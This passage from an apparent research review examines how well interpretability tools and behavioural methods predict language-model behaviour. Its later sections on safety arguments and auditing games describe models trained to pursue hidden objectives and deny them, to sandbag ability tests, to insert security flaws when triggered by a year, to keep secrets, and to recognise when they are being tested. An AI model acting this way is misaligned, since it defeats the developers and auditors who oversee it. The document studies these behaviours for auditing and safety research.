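Part of the problem was that the sparse autoencoder discarded relevant information. Smith and colleagues compared a linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations with one trained on the originals. The probe trained on reconstructions performed worse by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on new ones. Testing a tool only on familiar inputs can therefore hide how much relevant information it loses on a different distribution.

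Smith and colleagues caution that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not help. They had also used sparse-autoencoder features to clean the data. Using one feature, they found that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they removed this pattern, which the linear probe could otherwise have learned. Their probe predicted whether a request was harmful, so the experiment tests how well researchers can detect a concept in new prompts. It does not test how well they can predict behaviour, such as whether the model would comply with the request.

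Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a similar result on eight other shifted datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They translated some prompts into another language, for example, and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations generalised better than classifiers built on sparse-autoencoder features. The features helped researchers spot problems in datasets, but simpler methods gave similar results.

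*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) considers linear probes on networks that represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, so that the concepts overlap. A probe can then separate two classes on familiar combinations of concepts but fail on new ones, because no single linear boundary works for all combinations. The near-perfect results of the probe for harmful requests may therefore depend partly on the particular prompts in the test.

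None of this contradicts Huang and colleagues' results, because they selected activations by their effect on the answer, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns features that help reconstruct activations.

### A sparse-feature audit of GPT-2's errors

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used sparse-autoencoder features to predict GPT-2 small's failures directly. Their test had no distribution shift, since they trained and tested classifiers on different parts of the same 300 two-name prompts. GPT-2 small represents each token with 768 numbers, which the sparse autoencoder turned into 24,576 features. They ranked the features by how much each one's activity differed between the model's successes and failures.

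A classifier that used the top 100 features had an AUC-ROC of 0.927, and one that used the original 768 numbers scored 0.929. The researchers could name and look up the features, but using them did not improve the predictions.

The cryptographic-keys feature alone had an AUC-ROC of 0.839. Predicting failure whenever the prompt contains "the keys" would work about as well, with an AUC-ROC of 0.838. That rule would catch 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flag 3 of the 239 successes. The feature also ranked first in only one of the researchers' five sets of prompts.

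### Comparisons with text and with other models

An internal reading is most useful if it provides information that an observer couldn't get from the text. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for deception, cites mixed results on this question. Probes did at least as well as text-only monitors at detecting dishonest answers to unsafe requests, but internal tools did not help an automated auditor look for misaligned behaviour. Probes may still be preferable because they often detect problems earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that process the text, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

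Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own activations on the question or a different model's. Overall, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage, partly because models tend to get the same questions right. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions but none for mathematics. A probe that predicts errors well may therefore be detecting that a question is hard, rather than something specific to the network.

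In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and varied which of its activations the monitors used. They gave four models moral questions with a hint that favoured one answer, and trained monitors to tell whether the hint had changed the model's choice. Some monitors used the activations that had produced the answer. Others used activations from the same model when it processed the same conversation in a different format, with an added instruction, or in different words.

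Monitors that used the original activations had AUC-ROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on this task. Across all experiments, they beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. The advantage was often larger on questions where rewording changed the model's answer without the hint. On those questions, the AUC-ROC of a simple score based on the model's relative confidence in the two answers fell by up to 0.275. Original activations may therefore matter most when the text is least informative. But the alternative monitors also used the target model's activations, so their success does not show that the text alone would have been enough.

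A harder test is to predict how a model would respond to a changed prompt without running it on that prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours and measured how edits to the prompt affected them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

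The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations on the original conversation, including a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The edited feature and the behaviour often both appeared in the tools' output, but almost never with a statement that one caused the other. Unlike Huang and colleagues' predictions, these were made in advance, and the activations showed how the model processed the original prompt, not what it would do with the edited one.

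Two other results are more encouraging. In an experiment with one model, Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors to predict, from conversations without a hint, whether adding a particular hint would change the answer. The original activations again improved the predictions. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), monitors predicted features of a model's reply from the prompt alone, such as whether a joke would open with a greeting. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did better than every other method tested, although Karvonen and colleagues had found no benefit from the same kind of tool. Activations on a prompt may reveal more about the reply the model is about to give than about how an edit would change it.

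## Predicting behaviour from behaviour alone

Behavioural extrapolation uses only past outputs, so researchers can apply it to networks whose mechanisms are unknown. They have tested it on thousands of models and on changes ranging from fog in photographs to a move between hospitals. At its best, it gives a numerical prediction with a known margin of error, whereas predictions from the two-name circuit in GPT-2 small gave only the direction of a change.

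The methods predict different quantities, though. Some estimate a model's average accuracy on a new set of inputs. Others estimate the chance that it will get a particular question right, or that a rare output will appear at least once in millions of requests. A developer might know a model's accuracy to within a percentage point without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

### A straight line across models

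In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on the same data, then measured each model's accuracy on new examples from the same source and on a test set that differed in some way. They plotted the two accuracies against each other for more than 3,000 models in all.

On many shifts, plotting models' accuracy on the new data against their accuracy on the familiar data gave an almost perfectly straight line. For example, 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 did worse on CIFAR-10.2, a second collection put together in closely the same way, but a straight line fitted to their CIFAR-10 accuracies accounted for 99.7% of the variation in their CIFAR-10.2 accuracies (R² = 0.997). Making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more data moved it along the line. Older techniques, such as classifying a picture by its nearest neighbours in the training set,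 followed the same line as neural networks.

The line is straightest after a rescaling called the probit transform, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the relation is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b,

where a and b depend on the shift. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0 on this scale, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. Once someone has measured a and b, a new model's familiar accuracy is enough for an advance forecast of its average accuracy on the shifted set.

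Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen. Suppose that the examples of two classes form round clouds in a space with many dimensions, centred on μ and −μ and with spread σ. A linear classifier decides which side of a boundary an example falls on. If w is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(w·μ/σ). Now let the shift move the first centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, move the other centre to match, and change the spread to γσ. On the probit scale, the new accuracy is

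(α/γ) · (w·μ/σ) + (β/γσ) · (w·Δ).

The first term is the old value times a constant that is the same for every classifier. The second is close to zero, because in a high-dimensional space a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. All the classifiers therefore lie close to a line with slope α/γ.

This argument requires the shift to be unrelated to the classifiers. Someone who knew w could choose Δ to align with it, and Miller and colleagues note that the relation between accuracy on familiar and new inputs can then be highly non-linear. The dollar signs that made CLIP label pictures as piggy banks were such a shift, because researchers chose them with CLIP in mind. Accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on pictures an attacker has altered.

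### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

To find a and b for a new shift, researchers would normally need the right answers for some of the new inputs, which can be expensive to collect. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimates a and b without those answers, by measuring how often two networks give the same answer. Where accuracy followed a line, so did agreement, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept.

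The simplest version of their method takes a set of networks, measures how often each pair agrees on familiar inputs and on new ones, and fits a line to the results. It then uses that line to convert each network's familiar accuracy into an estimate of its new accuracy. On CIFAR-10.1, another copy of CIFAR-10, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a network that is right 95% of the time on familiar pictures:

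1. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.645.
2. The line gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205, or about 1.205.
3. Φ(1.205) is about 0.886, so the estimate is 88.6%.

The line fitted using the correct labels had a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, which gives 87.9%, so the estimate is off by less than a percentage point. On CIFAR-10.2 the two lines matched less well, and the same calculation gives 87.6%, compared with 83.6% from the line fitted using labels.

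A refined version also uses each network's agreement with the others. Its average error was between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points on the eight shifts where agreement followed a line, and it was usually more accurate than estimates based on the networks' confidence. On two shifts where agreement did not follow a line, the average error was about 5 points. A developer can check whether agreement follows a line before she has any right answers, so she can see when the estimate may be less accurate. Baek and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage over its rivals.

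The method needs more than one network. These can be copies saved at different stages of a single training run, which gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points in two tests. Fine-tuned copies of one large pretrained model are harder to use because they may be too alike. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that the method worked reliably with such copies only if each started with different random weights in its final layer. Models pretrained on different data could also be combined into a suitable set. The method requires running every network on the new inputs, so its estimate isn't an advance forecast.

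Ranking models is easier than estimating their accuracy. An older method uses the rate of agreement as an estimate of accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared such methods, found that this method's estimates on the RxRx1 dataset had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the models' true accuracy, so it put the models in almost the right order. When Baek and colleagues tried the method with other models on a version of the same dataset, its estimates were wrong by 8.7 points on average.

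### Where the line breaks

Under some shifts, accuracy on familiar data has no linear relationship with accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained networks to detect breast cancer in tissue from some hospitals and tested them on tissue from another. Networks that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is chance, and 95% on the new one. Pizzochero and Ratti's classifier, trained on a similar task, transferred well, but its performance at the first hospital could not have guaranteed that.

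Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the relation, to an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures, the R² rose to 0.93. In the simple model of two clouds, the linear relation holds if a shift changes only the size of the clouds, but fails if it changes their shape. This gives some idea of when to expect a linear relation, though few real shifts can be described as simply as added noise.

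Later work found cases where the line slopes downward. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, showed on several datasets that models with higher accuracy on familiar data can do worse on shifted data. When this happens, researchers who keep only the models with the best familiar accuracy would discard the ones that generalise best and miss the pattern. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that one cause is noisy training data combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the answer. They prove a lower limit on the error of a linear classifier under these conditions.

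A line that fits well overall can also hide failures within groups of examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard shifted test sets for groups on which the relation breaks down, and found some whose examples are related in meaning. Such a search will turn up some bad groups by chance, but chance is less likely to produce groups with a shared meaning. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* gives a chest X-ray example in which some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, even though average performance at the second hospital was high. A developer could repeat the agreement check within a group, but only if she already knew which group to check.

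### Predicting success on a particular question

A model's average score can't be used to predict which questions it will get wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 71.3% of a large set of questions that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) compiled for *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Someone who knew only that figure would give the model the same 71.3% chance of being right on every question.

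Zhou and colleagues instead rate what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for features such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, and how unusual the question is. A language model applies the scales to each question's text. The resulting collection, ADeLe, has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

Running a model on ADeLe shows how its success rate falls as each demand rises. The model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question needs 4. This is a kind of explanation, but it is based on what the question requires rather than on how the network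 computes its answer.

For more accurate forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models. Its only inputs were the 18 demands and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess, and its output was the probability that the model would answer correctly. They compared it with a predictor that used standard numerical representations of the question's words, and with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the question text. Their preprint, which preceded publication in *Nature* in April 2026, gives the average AUC-ROC, weighted towards the more accurate models:

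| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From tasks held out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

On held-out benchmarks, the demand-based predictor's score fell to 0.75, and the scores of the other two predictors fell much further. The demand-based predictor's probabilities stayed fairly well calibrated. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 0.01 on familiar tasks, 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

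The held-out questions were new to the predictor, but the language models may have been trained on similar ones. The results therefore show that a model's record on some benchmarks helps predict its performance on others, but not necessarily on inputs unlike its training data. The scores are also hard to compare with those for counterfactual simulation. Huang and colleagues ranked answers within a single task, whereas ADeLe mixes tasks of very different difficulty, so part of a predictor's score can come from telling hard tasks from easy ones.

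Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop on new benchmarks mainly to gaps in the data. Even 63 tasks leave many combinations of demands untested, and few questions were hard enough for the best models to get wrong. More data might fix this. But the method predicts only whether an answer will be right, not which wrong answer the model will give, and it measures what a model can do more than what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring AI systems' tendencies, describes prompts with the same 18 ratings.

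### Rare outputs among many requests

A developer may care more about whether a model will ever do something dangerous than about its average accuracy. If the model does so once in ten million requests, a test of 10,000 requests will almost certainly miss it, but a popular product could receive ten million requests in a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the requests that come closest to causing trouble. For each test request they estimate p, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is a particular piece of text, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, without waiting for the text to appear. They then convert p into a score,

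s = −ln(−ln p),

which is higher for riskier requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests a simple form for the upper end of such scores. The share of requests with a score above s should fall roughly as e^(k − cs), where k and c are constants that the researchers fit to the highest scores in the test. Setting this share to 1/n gives the score that about one request in n should exceed. Converted back into a probability, the riskiest of n requests should have

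−ln pₙ ≈ A · n^(−1/c), with A = e^(−k/c).

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm of the probability has halved, from −8 to −4. If it keeps halving with every hundredfold increase in the number of requests, the riskiest of a million should have about a one in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100 million about a one in ten chance.

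Jones and colleagues tested forecasts as the number of requests grew by up to a thousandfold, on behaviours including helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. Most of their forecasts of the highest risk came within a factor of ten of the measured value. That is a wide margin for most purposes, but a developer may still be able to tell whether to expect a problem in the first week or not for years.

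The forecast estimates how large the highest risk will be but doesn't identify which request will be the riskiest. It also applies only to more requests of the same kind. If people start to use the model for something new, or attackers look for weak points, the scores will come from a different distribution and the fitted constants may no longer apply.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared searching over inputs with extrapolating from a model's internals. The task was to estimate how often a small transformer would rank a chosen token first on a given distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton chose tokens for which this almost never happened, and the estimates had to be made without drawing enough random inputs to observe it.

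One approach, importance sampling, oversamples the inputs likely to produce the rare token, then gives each one less weight to compensate. If the model outputs the token on one input in a million, 10,000 random inputs will probably contain no examples. If the researchers make such inputs a thousand times more common, they should see about ten. Counting each as a thousandth of an example gives 0.01 examples in 10,000 inputs, or one in a million. The other approach, activation extrapolation, records the model's activations on random inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would output the rare token.

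Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain random sampling. This is limited support for studying inputs. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find inputs likely to produce the output, so their search needed access to the weights. Activation extrapolation relied on a general assumption about the shape of the distribution rather than an account of how the model chooses its output, so the comparison doesn't test what a known mechanism would add. Importance sampling also depends on finding inputs that produce the output. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a long password, the search may never find the password, and the estimate would then be far too low.

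### Training one model to forecast another

Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained networks called behaviour forecasters to predict what a reasoning model will do. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long piece of working before it answers. The forecaster reads the prompt, the working and the answer from a single run, and predicts one of two quantities:

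- **Rerun consistency:** the probability that the model will give the same answer if someone runs it again on the same prompt.
- **Counterfactual sensitivity:** for each part of the prompt, how much removing that part would lower the probability of the same answer.

The researchers obtained the training data by running the reasoning model ten times on each prompt and, for the second quantity, ten times on each shortened version. This takes a lot of computation, but only once. Afterwards the forecaster needs just one pass over an existing run. Unlike the monitors that check whether an answer is right, it makes forecasts about prompts that nobody has run, although they closely resemble one that somebody has.

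The main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open seven-billion-parameter model, and the data covered logic puzzles, factual claims and mathematical word problems. Levy and colleagues scored forecasts by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the cases in the right order and 0 if they are unrelated to that order. The forecasters scored 0.72 for sensitivity and 0.57 for consistency. Two simple signals from the target model, its attention to each part of the prompt and the probability it gave its answer, scored 0.16 and 0.13.

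A stronger baseline gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the same runs and the same prediction task. The forecasters beat both. On a second target, Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster scored 0.65 for sensitivity and 0.74 for consistency, while the better of the two baseline models scored 0.52 and 0.27. The baseline models are much larger than the forecasters but weren't trained on the target's behaviour, so the comparison mainly shows the value of training on a large record of past behaviour.

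How much of this survives on unfamiliar data depends on how unfamiliar it is. A forecaster trained on factual claims without numerical ones still beat both readers on numerical claims. A harder test was to train on two of the three datasets and forecast on the third, first with no further training and then after at most about 600 steps of training on the new dataset:

| Dataset held out | Sensitivity, before and after | Consistency, before and after |
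|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.37 → 0.64 | 0.24 → 0.54 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.45 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.44 |
| Word problems | 0.65 → 0.85 | 0.12 → 0.19 |

Before the extra training, forecasts of consistency were of little use, and on logic puzzles they were worthless. The extra training helped, but it requires running the target model many times on the new kind of prompt, which already shows a developer much of what she wanted to forecast. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how well forecasters would do on tasks very different from those in training.

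They conclude that the written working contains information about future behaviour that is not apparent from simply reading it. Their comparisons support this for consistency, since leaving out the working cut the score from 0.57 to 0.32. For sensitivity, leaving it out while keeping the rest of the input in the same arrangement barely changed the score (0.72 and 0.71). The forecaster seems to have learned, mostly from the prompt and the answer, which parts of a prompt usually matter.

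Each forecaster also starts as a copy of the target model, so it doesn't rely on behaviour alone. Starting from random weights instead lowered the scores to 0.53 and 0.48. Something in the target's weights evidently helps to predict its behaviour, but nobody has described what it is.

### Models with the same record

Extrapolating from behaviour is hardest when the networks being compared have behaved alike so far. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. They scored almost the same on the standard test, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%.

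McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentences designed to catch models that rely on shared words instead of grammar. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. On examples that swap subject and object, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A trend fitted to many models could at best have predicted the 100 copies' average accuracy. A developer with one copy would have learned almost nothing from its standard score about whether it was among the best or the worst on these examples.

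She could have found this out by testing a few swapped sentences, just as one could with a parentheses network by testing a few well-chosen strings, but the standard record gave her no reason to try them.

Measurements of internals may help to separate such models even when nobody can describe their mechanism. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) reports on image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different settings, all with test accuracies between 88% and 95%. The researchers trained a new linear classifier on each network's features to recognise categories absent from the original training. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only weakly related to how well these classifiers did, but some measures of how the network arranged its activations for different categories reliably predicted which classifiers would do poorly. The experiment tested how useful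 a network's features are for a new task, so it does not show that these measures would predict the network's own answers to unfamiliar pictures.

In *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue for better behavioural evidence instead. They object to judging AI agents, which take many actions in pursuit of a goal, only by whether they succeed. One agent might fix a bug by finding its cause, and another by writing special cases that satisfy the tests. Both pass, but the second fix will probably fail on new inputs. Cherep and colleagues define a behavioural test as a measurement of an agent's actions that differs whenever a property of interest differs, even if the success scores are equal. They propose analysing sequences of actions automatically and changing one feature of an environment at a time to see how the agent responds.

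The goal this definition sets can be difficult to meet. Two copies of BERT might behave identically in every environment the testers build but differently in one they never considered. An agent might also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Cherep and colleagues themselves draw the lesson from animal research that failing to detect an ability doesn't prove it is absent.

They regard mechanistic interpretability as complementary to behavioural testing. They think it can support strong claims about causes inside a system, but that it is hard to turn those claims into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments. They therefore suggest using behavioural tests to find a pattern, then interpretability to work out how the system produces it. Wang and colleagues worked in the opposite order, using the two-name circuit to choose new prompts to test.

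## What the evidence supports in a safety argument

A safety argument gives reasons to believe that an AI system will not cause a particular harm in a particular use. For example, a developer might use evidence about how a coding model works, how it has behaved in tests, or both to argue that it will never insert security flaws on purpose.

### The premises of each argument

An argument from the model's mechanism needs three premises:

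- Correctness: the developer has described the mechanism correctly on the inputs she studied.
- Stability: the same mechanism produces the output on the inputs the model will receive in use.
- Completeness: nothing left out of the description can decide the output.

If these are true, and the mechanism as described never inserts a flaw, the model won't either. An argument from behaviour has two premises:

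- Coverage: the tests represent the inputs the model will receive in use.
- Consistency: the model acts the same way when nobody is testing it.

If these assumptions are true and the model inserted no flaws in testing, it should rarely insert them in use. This conclusion is weaker because tests can only put an upper limit on the rate of flaws. After 10,000 representative tests without a flaw, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Forecasts of rare outputs can extend the limit to larger numbers of similar requests.

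The model described earlier inserted flaws when the prompt said 2024 but not when it said 2023. If every test prompt said 2023, the coverage premise would be false. A circuit found on those prompts might correctly describe what the model does with them, but it would leave out whatever part of the model responds to 2024. If a different model had learned to recognise tests, the consistency premise would be false, and adding more topics to the tests would not fix that.

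| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Ablations and activation swaps on the inputs studied | Several descriptions can pass the same experiments |
| Stability | Advance forecasts on new kinds of input | Researchers seldom record the forecast before they see the outputs |
| Completeness | Worst-case proofs, and checks on whether the description reproduces the model's errors | Compact proofs cover only tiny networks |
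| Coverage | Comparison of test inputs with records of real use | Use can change after release |
| Consistency | Comparison of behaviour in tests with behaviour in use | The harm may come before anyone notices a difference |

Completeness is the hardest of these to support. The published two-name circuit had a nearly perfect average score but missed most of the model's errors. Stability is almost as hard to support. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed predicting model behaviour in unseen situations among the goals of interpretability, and judged that the field was still far from achieving most of those goals.

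### Auditing games

On large models, researchers have mostly tested whether auditors can find a planted problem, which is a less demanding test than these premises require. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue high training scores in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal this. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three detected the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. In another auditing game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) used models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Auditors could not identify these models from inputs and outputs alone.

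The second game is evidence that auditors sometimes need more than conversation with a model. But a team can't play again once it knows the answer, so we can't tell from one game how much of the result came from the tool and how much from the skill of the people using it.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat the audit as often as researchers like. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They installed the behaviour in each model using either chats that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of replies that kept the behaviour secret or KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.

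The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used no internals. In each of them, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the target:

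- Text completion, in which the target continues raw text outside the chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
- User sampling, in which the target writes the user's next message instead of its own, raised it to 53.2%.
- Prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the target's reply and the target continues, raised it to 51.6%.

Without the second model's prompts, these techniques did no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five tools that read or alter activations. Their average effect depended on how the target had been trained:

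| Behaviour installed with | Training against confession | Average change from internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Example replies | +6.7 points |
| Chats | Example replies | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Chats | KTO | −3.8 points |

Some of this is due to how the agent used the tools. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed it up. Other tools gave misleading evidence. When the researchers altered activations to make the target more honest, the target often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

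### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use information while denying that they had it. The first gave hints about a secret word without saying it, the second followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and the third gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret, with or without help from a tool.

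The internal tools included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word probabilities as if they came from the last layer. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a model whose secret word was "smile" never said it, but the word's logit-lens probability rose sharply around layers 30 to 37 while the model gave hints.

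Cywiński and colleagues found that internal tools usually helped the auditor on ordinary requests. The same readings taken from the original model, before it had learned the secret, generally did not help, so the signal came from the secret itself. But on direct questions about the secret, prefilling and user sampling did much better than internal tools, with success rates above 90% for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. No method worked well for the secret word.

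The researchers think internal tools did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret. The network has to represent the word "smile" to give a hint about it, but not to say "I can't tell you". An auditor who found nothing in the activations during a refusal would therefore learn little about whether the model had a secret.

### Whether planted problems resemble real ones

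How researchers train a test model can make internal tools look better or worse than they are. For an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word and gender models without mixing in unrelated chats. This biased the models' activations towards their secrets and made internal tools unrealistically effective on the secret word. In the published experiments, unrelated examples outnumbered those about the secret by ten to one.

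The distortion can also go the other way, making a tool look less useful than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined models from the *Pando* benchmark, which had learned to make decisions by hidden rules. The original training had damaged the models' general abilities, and they scored only 85.7% as well as the unmodified model in ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them on the same rules, using pairs of preferred and rejected replies, which undid much of the damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Zhong and colleagues had found that the logit lens gave no reliable benefit on *Pando*, and damage to the test models may be part of the reason. However, this evidence is a correlation and covers only one of nine tools.

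Behaviours that nobody planted may be harder to detect from activations than planted ones. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted secret often appears as an active concept that the prompt doesn't mention, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. When a model misreads a function because the function's parameters are called "max" and "min", the cause is already in the prompt and nothing stands out. This may explain why tools that had helped in auditing games did not help the researchers' predictor with natural behaviours. Success rates from auditing games therefore don't reliably estimate how often the same tools would find a real problem in a commercial model, and it isn't clear whether they are too high or too low.

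### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda, who runs a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to provide such safeguards against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

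Nanda accepts that behavioural methods have serious flaws, since models can already detect when someone is evaluating them. But he objects that people who dismiss behavioural tests for this reason often don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Networks represent many concepts in overlapping ways, and the best tools for separating them make errors, so confident conclusions would be difficult even if no model hid its reasoning. He also thinks it implausible that anyone could be highly confident about a complex property of any complex system across unpredictable situations.

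Nanda's objection about proving a negative concerns the completeness premise. Researchers can find evidence of a circuit for deception, but if they find none, he asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He also asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model.

One commenter replied that 99.9% would be enough, because researchers could then run only the part they understood and leave out the rest. This would make the completeness premise true by construction. Another commenter answered that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. Another reply was that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that nobody has interpreted, for instance in the exact values of its features, so a system built from supposedly understood parts could still contain something nobody understood. Running only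 the understood part is sound in principle, but these replies show that current tools are far from making it possible.

Nanda still sees a role for interpretability as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy", alongside methods such as reading a model's written reasoning and setting traps to see whether it misbehaves. He also allows that AI systems doing research could make breakthroughs he can't foresee. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), he described how his team had moved from trying to understand models completely to work it could check on measurable tasks. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work.

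### Behaviour that tests never trigger

The opposing case starts from the weakness of the consistency premise. A sufficiently capable deceptive model could say whatever its testers wanted to hear, but faking its internal processing seems much harder. Barez and colleagues also warn that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the essay that prompted Nanda's, that developers can currently discover each of a huge number of possible jailbreaks only by trying it. If they could look inside a model, he suggests, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

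A commenter on Nanda's essay added that questioning a model may work better in research than in practice. Companies put far more effort into making a product sound friendly than researchers put into their test models, so a product's answers may be less revealing. *Pando* gives some support for this. When Zhong and colleagues trained models to give false explanations of their decisions, questioning the models reduced prediction accuracy from 75.0% to 73.1%, while gradient-based tools still improved it.

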